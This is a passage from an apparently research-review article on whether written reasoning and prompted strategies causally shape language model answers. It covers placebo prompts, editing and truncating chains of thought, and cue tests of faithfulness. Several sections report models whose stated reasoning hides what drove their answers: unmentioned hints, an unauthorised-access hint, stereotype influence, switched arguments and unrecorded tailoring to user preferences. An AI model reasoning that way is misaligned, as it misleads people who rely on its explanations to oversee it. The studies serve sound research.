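Users usually get one attempt, and on a single attempt the full instructions raised the small model's score from 5.5% to 37.2%, a larger gain than with eight attempts. İşcan did not collect single-attempt scores for the placebo or the headings, so the source of that gain is unknown.

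The choice of outcome also mattered. In a separate test on three design cases, İşcan had Claude grade outputs on a 20-point scale instead of running them. The average was 4.6 without instructions, 9.1 with the headings and 14.4 with the full instructions. The gap between the last two scores may overstate the content's value, because the same grader gave 10 points out of 20 for substance to a text with Popperian labels but no code or procedure. A grader that gives points for a strategy's vocabulary will favour the strategy over any placebo, whether or not the strategy improves the work.

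### Feedback about errors

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applies the same idea to code repair. When a program fails a test, developers often show the model what went wrong and ask it to try again. A second attempt might succeed even without this information, though people usually assume the model uses it.

The test used 40 programming tasks that had proved hard for small models (at most 1.5 billion parameters). One prompt included facts about the model's actual errors. The placebo kept the task and the layout but replaced those facts with neutral text. Each prompt got four attempts per task, and a task counted as unlocked if at least one attempt passed the public tests. The prompt with the real errors unlocked 10 tasks, and the placebo unlocked 12.

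İşcan also tried to teach the error content through training. A model trained on 1,964 examples of failed code with matching error descriptions unlocked 8 tasks, the same number as the untrained model. A model trained on the same descriptions assigned to the wrong tasks unlocked 10.

These results show no benefit from error content, but they don't rule out a sizeable one. A rough calculation that treats the two prompts as independent puts the effect of real error content between −25 and +15 percentage points, or between ten fewer tasks unlocked than with the placebo and six more. İşcan did not test for equivalence and says the results are not evidence of it. The prompts were not exactly matched in length, and passing the public tests doesn't guarantee a correct program. İşcan had required real error content to unlock at least five more tasks than the placebo before crediting the content.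 It did not, so the claimed benefit remains unproven for these small models. Larger models may make better use of the same feedback.

### Padding in place of an argument

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how one model's reasoning affects another model that reads it. After Qwen2.5-7B answered a multiple-choice question correctly, a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model argued for a wrong answer, and Qwen answered again. The researchers varied what accompanied the argument.

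| Added to the argument | Share of cases in which Qwen adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the question | 32.4% |

Adding the reasoning raised Hunyuan's persuasiveness by 19.5 points, and padding alone raised it by 16. The persuasion rate rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000. A single statement of the conclusion surrounded by padding persuaded Qwen about 73% of the time, so repetition matters less than the table suggests.

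The last row shows that content could still make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the replacement text and may have included doubts about the wrong answer, and so made Qwen less likely to accept it. The replacement's length was also not matched to the original's, although length alone is unlikely to push persuasion 14 points below the level with nothing added.

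Padding worked here when it accompanied an argument that already favoured the wrong answer. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tested neutral text without such an argument. It reports that accuracy stayed close to 100% when each round began with a neutral paragraph as long as the persuasive one, while a single persuasive paragraph lowered accuracy much more. The two results are compatible if length makes an existing argument more convincing but does little to change a model's answer without one.

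Neither experiment tested a strategy that a model itself follows. Experiments that replace a model's own reasoning with filler are a separate kind because they change the text between the instruction and the answer.

### When content beats the placebo

Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, found that a strategy's content helped in a task about persuasion. A model had to judge which of two replies on a Reddit debating forum had changed the original poster's mind. The strategy had it check each reply for six rhetorical techniques, such as attacking someone's reputation, distracting from the topic or oversimplifying. For each technique, the model wrote an analysis and then scored the reply from 1 to 10. The reply with the higher average score was taken as the model's answer.

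For the placebo, the researchers asked the model for a general analysis of the reply's persuasiveness, using six differently worded prompts that were longer than the strategy prompts. The model again gave six scores, which the researchers averaged. They had also tried a short general prompt that produced a single score. The table shows accuracy on 807 pairs of replies, where guessing would give 50%.

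| Model | Short general prompt | Length-matched placebo | Six techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.2% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1% | 58.4% | 61.8% |

The strategy scored higher than the placebo on all four models, by 0.1 to 5.2 points and by 3 on average. Labruna and colleagues conclude that reasoning about persuasion strategies is the main source of the improvement. They report no significance test for this comparison, and a 3-point difference on 807 pairs could be chance for any one model. The agreement across models is more convincing, though they all judged the same pairs.

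Gemma's result depends heavily on the choice of control. The strategy's advantage is 5.2 points over the placebo but only 1.6 over the short prompt, because the long placebo made Gemma worse. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant context leads reasoning models to write shorter reasoning, and that a prompt asking for maximum effort did not remove the difference. A long placebo could therefore lower accuracy and make the strategy look better than it is. Labruna's team also included a short control, which makes this easier to spot.

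Another difference is that the strategy used six different questions, while the placebo used one question in six wordings. Averaging six different judgements may improve accuracy even if the particular questions hardly matter. A placebo with questions about six unrelated features of a reply, such as its spelling, tone and use of examples, could test this.

Sivakumar and colleagues' experiment on occupational stereotypes gives clearer evidence that content matters, since stating the reverse of each stereotype greatly reduced bias and irrelevant statements did not. In the household tasks, examples of the wrong kind of task also had a very large effect. The useful content in both cases was specific, either a statement about the occupation in question or a sequence of actions to copy. General advice to test a program severely may add less because a model trained on a lot of code has already learned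 to follow similar advice. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a debiasing reminder about illusory correlations, which are apparent links between unrelated things, with a placebo reminder of about the same length. For one task, the placebo asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Both reminders changed internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the debiasing reminder substantially increased features associated with analytical and causal reasoning. The extra length and the general request for care therefore can't fully explain the internal change. Finding out whether this change makes the model less likely to see a false pattern requires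 comparing its answers under the two reminders.

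## Experiments that edit the written reasoning

When researchers edit a model's written reasoning, it is hard to know how the answer should change. For example, if someone deletes a sentence from a paragraph about fjords, no rule determines what the new estimate should be. A prescribed structure, such as a rubric, can solve this problem when a fixed rule connects it to the answer.

### Rubrics, checklists and traces

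*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used four benchmarks in which the model fills in a prescribed structure and then gives an answer that follows from it.

| Benchmark | What the model fills in | What the answer is | What the researchers edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | True/false rubric for a student's chemistry answer | Number of items marked true | One or more items |
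| AVeriTeC | Checklist of yes/no questions about a claim | Claim supported or refuted | Answers to the questions |
| TabFact | Query that checks a statement against a table | Result of the query | A column or an operator |
| CRUXEval | Line-by-line trace of a short Python function | Value the function returns | Value of a variable |

After the model answers, the researchers edit the structure and put it back as the beginning of the model's response, followed by words such as "Final grade". The model then writes only the answer. They keep the question the same and switch off random sampling, so any change in the answer comes from the edit.

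In one example, a student explains why each successive electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen3-8B marks seven of the eight rubric items true and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change one item from true to false. The rubric now implies a 6, and the model answers 6. If it had answered 7 again, the edit would have shown that the grade did not depend on that item, even though the first grade agreed with the rubric.

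Somov and colleagues measure these two things separately. Let C be the rule, m and y the model's own structure and answer, and m* and y* the edited structure and the answer that follows it.

- *Self-consistency* is the share of cases in which C(m) = y.
- *Strong faithfulness* is the share of cases in which C(m) = y and also C(m*) = y*.

The gap between them is the share of cases in which the answer matched the model's own structure but not the edited one.

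The silicon example passes both tests. In another example, the model marks four items true for a weaker student but gives a grade of 6. The researchers replace its rubric with the correct one, which has two true items, and the model answers 2. By the researchers' own counting rule, the original rubric supported a 4, but they describe it as supporting a 6 and present the case as a successful correction. The case therefore fails both tests, even though the model followed the edited rubric.

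The study covered twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The averages below come from its published results, and the gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | Answer matches own structure | Answer matches edited structure | Answer matches both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
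| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

The paper reports an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on the three benchmarks other than TabFact, though this range seems to leave out the largest model. Somov's team concludes that prescribed structures influence answers but don't reliably determine them.

The gap exaggerates how often models ignore the structure. Suppose a model always relies on its rubric but counts the items correctly only 80% of the time. It will match its own rubric in 80% of cases and, if its mistakes are independent, match both its own rubric and the edited one in 64%. The gap is 16 points even though the model never ignored the rubric. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. That comparison shows a fall of about 6 points on RiceChem, 15 on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval, while on TabFact models matched the edited query more often than their own. On RiceChem,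 the three largest models followed edited rubrics at least as often as their own. Most of the gap disappeared when an outside program applied the rule in place of the model.

### When ignoring the edit is correct

Qwen3-235B, the largest model, showed the clearest failure to follow an edit. On CRUXEval, its self-consistency was 0.74 but its strong faithfulness was only 0.16. It matched the edited trace in 17% of cases, so counting mistakes can't account for most of the gap between the two scores.

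But the model may have had a good reason to ignore the edit. In one of the study's examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace records y = 4 and the function returns 8. Changing the trace to y = 7 implies an answer of 14, but the function is still in the prompt, and the correct answer is still 8. A model that answers 8 is reasoning well about the code, even though it isn't relying on the edited trace.

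To test whether models were treating the edits as mistakes, the researchers added an instruction saying that someone might have altered the structure and that the structure should take priority over the question. For Qwen3-8B, strong faithfulness stayed at 0.30 on CRUXEval and rose from 0.52 to 0.62 on RiceChem. It did not change on AVeriTeC, where a more forceful version of the instruction lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21. Telling the model to follow the edits therefore did not reliably make it do so, at least for this small model. This matters to a doctor or teacher who wants to change a model's decision by correcting its checklist, even if there is a sensible reason for ignoring the correction.

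The results on corrections are also discouraging for such users. Most models followed counterfactual edits, which make a correct structure wrong, more often than corrections, which make a wrong structure right. The difference was largest on RiceChem and TabFact. However, the researchers could only correct structures that the model had got wrong, which are probably harder cases. A correction can also change several items at once, as it did for the weaker student. For both reasons, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edit's direction.

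Answers seem to depend more on a written structure, such as a checklist or query, when the model has no easier way to reach them. On AVeriTeC, models averaged 82% accuracy without filling in a checklist, which suggests they could judge the claim directly from the evidence. On TabFact, writing a query raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%, although strong faithfulness was only about 0.22. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

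### Cutting the reasoning short

For most free-form reasoning, no rule determines what the answer should be after an edit, so researchers often check only whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two of the most widely used tests. It illustrates them with a model that is asked what 5! equals, writes out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, gets 120 and states the answer.

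In a truncation test, researchers cut the written reasoning off after some sentence and ask the model for its answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first of six sentences as it does after all six, the other five probably didn't determine it. In the other test, researchers insert an error into the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues illustrate this by changing the result of a multiplication from 120 to 100. A model that relies on the text then answers 100.

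Models relied heavily on the written reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on it less. Lanham and colleagues also found that neither the extra computation nor the exact wording seemed to explain why a chain of thought improved accuracy, so its content may matter.

Truncation can detect changes too small to alter the answer. *LIFT* (2025) scores step i by how much the answer's log probability drops when that step and everything after it disappear:

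score(i) = log P(answer | question, all steps) − log P(answer | question, steps before i)

For instance, if a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full reasoning and 0.6 when the text stops before step 4, the score for step 4 is ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.41. The score measures the joint effect of step 4 and all later steps, so it can't show which of them mattered. Truncation has the advantage of adding no false or inconsistent text, although a demand for an answer halfway through a calculation is still an unusual input.

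The same tests can compare instructed strategies. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) tested prompts that have a model break a question into simpler ones and answer those first. Planted errors changed the final answer much more often with this strategy than with an ordinary chain of thought. However, truncation showed that when the model did everything in a single chain of thought, it often reached its eventual answer early, much as it did with ordinary reasoning. A prescribed strategy can therefore make answers more sensitive to errors in the text even if the later steps often add little.

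### Planted errors on easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied when planted errors affect the answer. They took correct model solutions with at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On school mathematics (GSM8K), they changed numbers or operations, for example replacing 2 with 7. On knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BBH), the planted errors were written claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

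The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, planted errors spread more on benchmarks that the model found harder. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning has little effect on the answer when a task is well within the model's ability, but that the answer comes to depend on it as the task approaches the limit of that ability. The reasoning-trained DeepSeek model recovered from most errors, even on benchmarks where its normal accuracy was low. Its results aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from only 1,603 continuations and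 a filtered set of longer solutions.

The BBH figure for Gemma is probably too high, because automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong. Two people checked a sample of 500 continuations by hand. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, errors had spread in 0% of cases on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH. The benchmarks rank in the same order as under automatic scoring, but the rise from GSM8K to BBH is much smaller.

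These results are also ambiguous. On easy problems, the model may hardly use its written steps, or it may use them but easily spot a false one. Someone who corrects a wrong subtotal on a restaurant bill may still use the other subtotals to reach the total. On a hard problem, a model may carry an error through because it can't tell that the step is wrong.

Jia and Mu tried to distinguish continuations that silently ignored the error from those that explicitly corrected it, for example by noting that the problem said 3 and not 7. Another language model judged the continuations, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. A model that silently writes the right number may also have detected the error internally. The results therefore show how strongly a false step constrains the answer, but not how much the original, correct steps contributed.

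### Difficulty and type of error

GSM8K was both the easiest of the three benchmarks and the only one with numerical errors, so comparing Gemma's results across them can't separate the effects of difficulty and error type. Jia and Mu therefore planted written errors in GSM8K solutions and numerical errors in multistep arithmetic, a harder task from BBH.

| Type of planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
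|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Written claim | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error spread more on the harder task, so the type of edit doesn't fully explain the difference between benchmarks. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

That figure understates the importance of the type of error, which made a difference of about 46 points on multistep arithmetic. The regression also estimated multistep arithmetic to be harder than the rest of BBH, even though written errors spread less there than on BBH as a whole. On two other BBH tasks, involving logic and counting, numerical errors spread slightly less than written ones, probably because they didn't change anything the answer relied on. Both the difficulty of the task and whether the edit changes the calculation that leads to the answer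 matter.

Comparisons within MMLU are more convincing because all the questions have four options and the researchers planted the same kinds of error in each subject. The share of planted errors that spread ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it.

### Removing one step at a time

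Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed sentences instead of corrupting them, which let them test 16 recent models without access to the models' internals. They split each response into sentences, which they treated as steps, then removed one and showed the model the question and the remaining steps in a new prompt. *Necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changed the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of steps that, shown alone with the question, led the model to its original answer.

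| Model | Sentiment, necessity | Sentiment, sufficiency | Maths, necessity | Maths, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. In genuine reasoning, a chain of thought improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In scaffolding, it improves accuracy but no particular step matters much. In decoration, it doesn't improve accuracy and individual steps don't matter. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine reasoning.

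The o4-mini results are hard to believe. In the sentiment task, the model says whether a film review is positive or negative, and it sees the review each time. Random guesses would match its original answer about half the time, but with a single step of reasoning it did so only 1.6% of the time. Most likely, many replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed answers. The researchers had already found a fault of this kind on another task, and fixing it cut Claude Opus's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%. OpenAI also doesn't show users o4-mini's full chain of thought, so the sentences the researchers removed probably came from the explanation the model writes afterwards.

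The evidence for scaffolding has the same weakness. Without a chain of thought, Kimi-K2.5 was right on only 3% of the reviews. Basu and Chakraborty tried several answer formats and concluded that the model could not answer without reasoning. But guessing whether a review was positive would be right about half the time, so missing or unreadable answers are again a better explanation.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Necessity was 15.4% with this instruction and 14.1% without it, a negligible difference on 100 reviews. The model wrote more about the importance of its steps, but its answers did not depend on those steps noticeably more.

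### Two steps that each suffice

Low necessity doesn't show that a model ignored its reasoning, because the reasoning may contain the same information twice. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs there are in three boxes of 12. Step A multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 36, and step B checks this by adding 12 + 12 + 12. If the model can't answer without at least one of these steps, but either is enough, then deleting only one won't change its answer.

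| Steps the model sees | Answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 36 |
| A only | 36 |
| B only | 36 |
| Neither | A guess |

Removing either step leaves the answer unchanged, so both have a necessity of zero, but the answer depends entirely on having one of them.

Redundancy could explain even the lowest scores, though Basu and Chakraborty argue that it can't. They say that if reasoning contains k independent routes to the answer, necessity should be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would imply at least 1,000 routes. But that bound implies at most 1,000 routes, so there could be only two. In the egg example, two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero.

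Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a score to detect such cases. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure the effect on the model's confidence in its answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps corrupted. The score is the average size of the two effects. In the egg example, corrupting B has no effect while A is intact. If A is already corrupt, corrupting B might lower the probability of 36 from 0.9 to 0.1. B would score (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4, although removing only B would make it look useless.

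Even with this correction, most steps scored low. In a Qwen2.5 model's solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, steps averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. About 12% of the steps in which the model checked its own work scored below 0.005. Telling a model to verify its answer may therefore produce checks that have almost no effect.

Zhao and colleagues take the AIME results as evidence against the idea that models rely more on their reasoning when problems are hard. The results don't necessarily contradict the finding that planted errors spread more on harder tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked for an answer directly after each step, and early in a long solution the model may be unlikely to answer correctly whether or not the step is correct. An error in that step could still lead to a wrong final answer if the model kept writing. Small changes to numbers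 are also a weak test of a step that mainly contributes a plan.

### The final answer line

Many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." A model that reads the solution can copy this number without using the reasoning before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed how much this copying can distort editing experiments.

Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B complete solutions from the GSM8K benchmark and introduced errors into the last third of each. Accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. When Garcia first removed the final answer sentence, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points rather than 76. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that the late steps contained the crucial reasoning. Garcia says both results come from matched sets of 300 problems, but the paper's tables list the first under a set of 100.

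A second experiment crossed correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect answer lines. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy.

| Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong | 95% | 2% |

The answer line affected accuracy more than the reasoning did. When the answer line was correct, faulty reasoning hardly reduced accuracy. Garcia emphasises this small difference, but reasoning had a much larger effect when the answer line was wrong: correct reasoning then raised accuracy from 2% to 40% (right-hand column). So the model did use the reasoning, but mainly when the answer line was wrong.

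The effect was much weaker in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. The two larger models were given a different version of the conflicting text, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the effect may be minor in the most capable current models.

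The answer line can also make earlier steps look unimportant. In the step-removal study, deleting an intermediate sentence usually leaves any final statement of the answer in place, so the model can repeat it. Jia and Mu avoided this by deleting everything after the planted error. They found that errors planted early spread more often than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%), the reverse of what Garcia found with the answer line present. However, some of their errors directly asserted a wrong answer, so those edits may work partly by giving the model an answer to copy.

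Garcia recommends three checks for editing studies: measuring how often the model is right from the question alone, noting where the text states the answer, and editing every part of the reasoning before deciding which part matters. The fjord experiment described earlier would also need the second check. If the paragraph arguing against the anchor ends by choosing 1,400, a model given that paragraph under another prompt could answer 1,400 even if it ignored every argument in it.

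### Unnatural text

Edited reasoning is usually text the model would not have written, so a changed answer may show only that the model handles strange text badly. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested this by comparing truncated reasoning with meaningless filler.

Qwen3-8B read group conversations and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3%. Most of the changes were towards speaking, which the model nearly always chose when it had no reasoning. Disrupting the usual format thus seems to push the model back towards its behaviour without reasoning, whatever the text contains, so the effect of cutting the reasoning short may not come from losing the second half of the argument.

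The 12.6-point difference between the two conditions is better evidence that content matters. Decisions matched the original more often with the first half of the real reasoning than with filler, by a margin far too large to be chance. Mendi and Bent call the effect of content modest, but their comparison measures only the value of the first half. The 27.7% of decisions that changed after truncation could have changed because the second half was missing, because the format was disrupted, or both.

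Another approach is to change the model's internal state at a step and leave the visible text alone. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this with editing the text. The model had to follow a chain of two to six made-up facts, such as who is related to whom among invented names, and write down each link. Because the prompt contained all the facts, the researchers could work out which answer should follow from a changed link. Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2% of cases when they edited the text, and in 76.9% when they replaced the internal activity at the same step with activity from a run in which the link was different.

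The researchers conclude that editing overstates how much answers depend on the original reasoning. When they compared the same items, the difference was 11.4 points. It was about 20 points on the shortest chains and 7 on the longest. One possible reason is that the model can see an edited word and reason from it afresh, even if it would not have used the original word that way.

But the internal method may also miss some dependence. When the researchers used it on the original fact in the prompt, which the model needed to solve the problem, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. That is below the 88.2% for text editing, so the method's limits probably explain part of the difference. Both methods gave high figures for such a small model. This suggests that answers can depend strongly on written steps when a problem requires the model to follow a chain of unfamiliar facts, which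 many easier benchmarks don't require.

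## Tests with planted cues

In a cue test, researchers add something to the question that favours one answer. They then know of one real influence on the model and can check whether its reasoning mentions it. This differs from editing experiments, in which researchers change the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C.
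2. Ask it again in a new conversation, with a cue that favours another option, such as a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases gives the cue as a reason.

If the answer changes to B on 100 of 500 questions, and the reasoning credits the professor in 30 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 30%. Some of the 100 answers may have changed by chance, because a model's output can vary between attempts, and in those cases there was no influence from the professor to acknowledge.

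Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included a suggested answer and worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The cues changed models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

### Telling a model to avoid stereotypes

Another of Turpin's tasks used a stereotype as the cue. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes about two people, and usually had no definite answer. Turpin's team added details about what each person was doing, weak evidence that a model could use to justify a stereotyped choice.

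*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 attempts. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

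Turpin's team also tried an instructed strategy by asking the model to make sure its answer "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) had used the same wording on BBQ. Matton's team tested this instruction on 30 of Turpin's questions. For each piece of information in a question, they measured how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited it. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so a score of 1 means that explanations cite information in proportion to its effect.

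| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The instruction did not make the explanations more faithful. The drop in GPT-3.5's score could be noise, since the 90% intervals around its two scores overlap heavily, but the individual answers suggest a reason for it. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 chose "undetermined" more often, whatever the people in the scene were doing. Their behaviour therefore affected its answers less, but its explanations cited that behaviour about as often as before.

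In the nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations were incomplete because they never mentioned gender. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation unsound if it cites something that did not influence the answer. Under the instruction, GPT-3.5's explanations also became less sound.

An answer of "can't tell" can have a hidden cause too. In one question, GPT-4o had to say whether a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a White woman asking about prices was trying to buy drugs. It picked the person asking about prices only 8% of the time, and usually said it couldn't answer. After the researchers removed race and gender from the scene, it picked that person 95% of the time. The mention of race and gender had evidently made it cautious, but its explanations never gave this as a reason.

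### Hints given to reasoning models

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, from a user's tentative opinion to a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint appeared to have changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study, notes as a limitation that the models did not need a chain of thought to use these hints, because they could just repeat the suggested answer.

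Some reasoning models acknowledge hints more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three methods of detecting acknowledgements in the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models are weak evidence that the models behave differently.

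How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions a hint mainly when it conflicts with the model's own working. In any case, a model's acknowledgement rate for one cue is a poor guide to how it will treat a different one.

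### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Planted hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it reasoned correctly about hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example for this question, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

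The study covered 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

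GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had two such pairs, or 0.04%. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous, which is enough to explain all the contradictions of the best models but not the highest rates.

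The contradictions don't prove that the model leaned towards "no" before it produced its argument. Changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall different facts, and it could then reach its answer by reasoning from them. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts and showed no change of argument. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs across models, it used the same facts and switched its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

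*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports another kind of natural case, in which the chain of thought leaves out so much that a reader couldn't predict what the model does, even though the stated reasoning gives no false reason.

### Preferences in messages and files

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, some very recent, with cues closer to ordinary use. Each cue was a user preference, such as a liberal or conservative leaning, and each question was one people disagree on, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email, and was either stated directly or left for the model to infer from raw material.

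The researchers required more than a mention of the preference. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. From this they calculated a rate of unacknowledged influence:

U = F × (1 − A)

F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and A is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. With Qwen3.5-9B, A was 0.87 when a tool returned a profile stating the preference, but 0.10 when the tool returned emails from which the model had to infer it.

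Results for GPT-OSS-120B show why F and A need separate attention. For preferences stated directly in the user's message, A rose from 0.15 at the low reasoning effort setting to 0.60 at medium and 0.82 at high, while F stayed about the same. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that F was 0.5 at all three settings.

| Reasoning effort | A | U if F = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15 | 0.425 |
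| Medium | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.82 | 0.09 |

With fuller reasoning, unacknowledged influence falls by 79% for any constant value of F. It falls because models acknowledge the influence more often, while their answers follow the user's preference as often as before.

Even the improvement in reporting is uncertain. Another language model judged whether the reasoning recorded the decision, and a judge has more places to find such a statement in a longer text. A second judge gave higher values of A for every model, though it reproduced the main comparisons. More effort also barely changed A for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling, so the pattern is not general.

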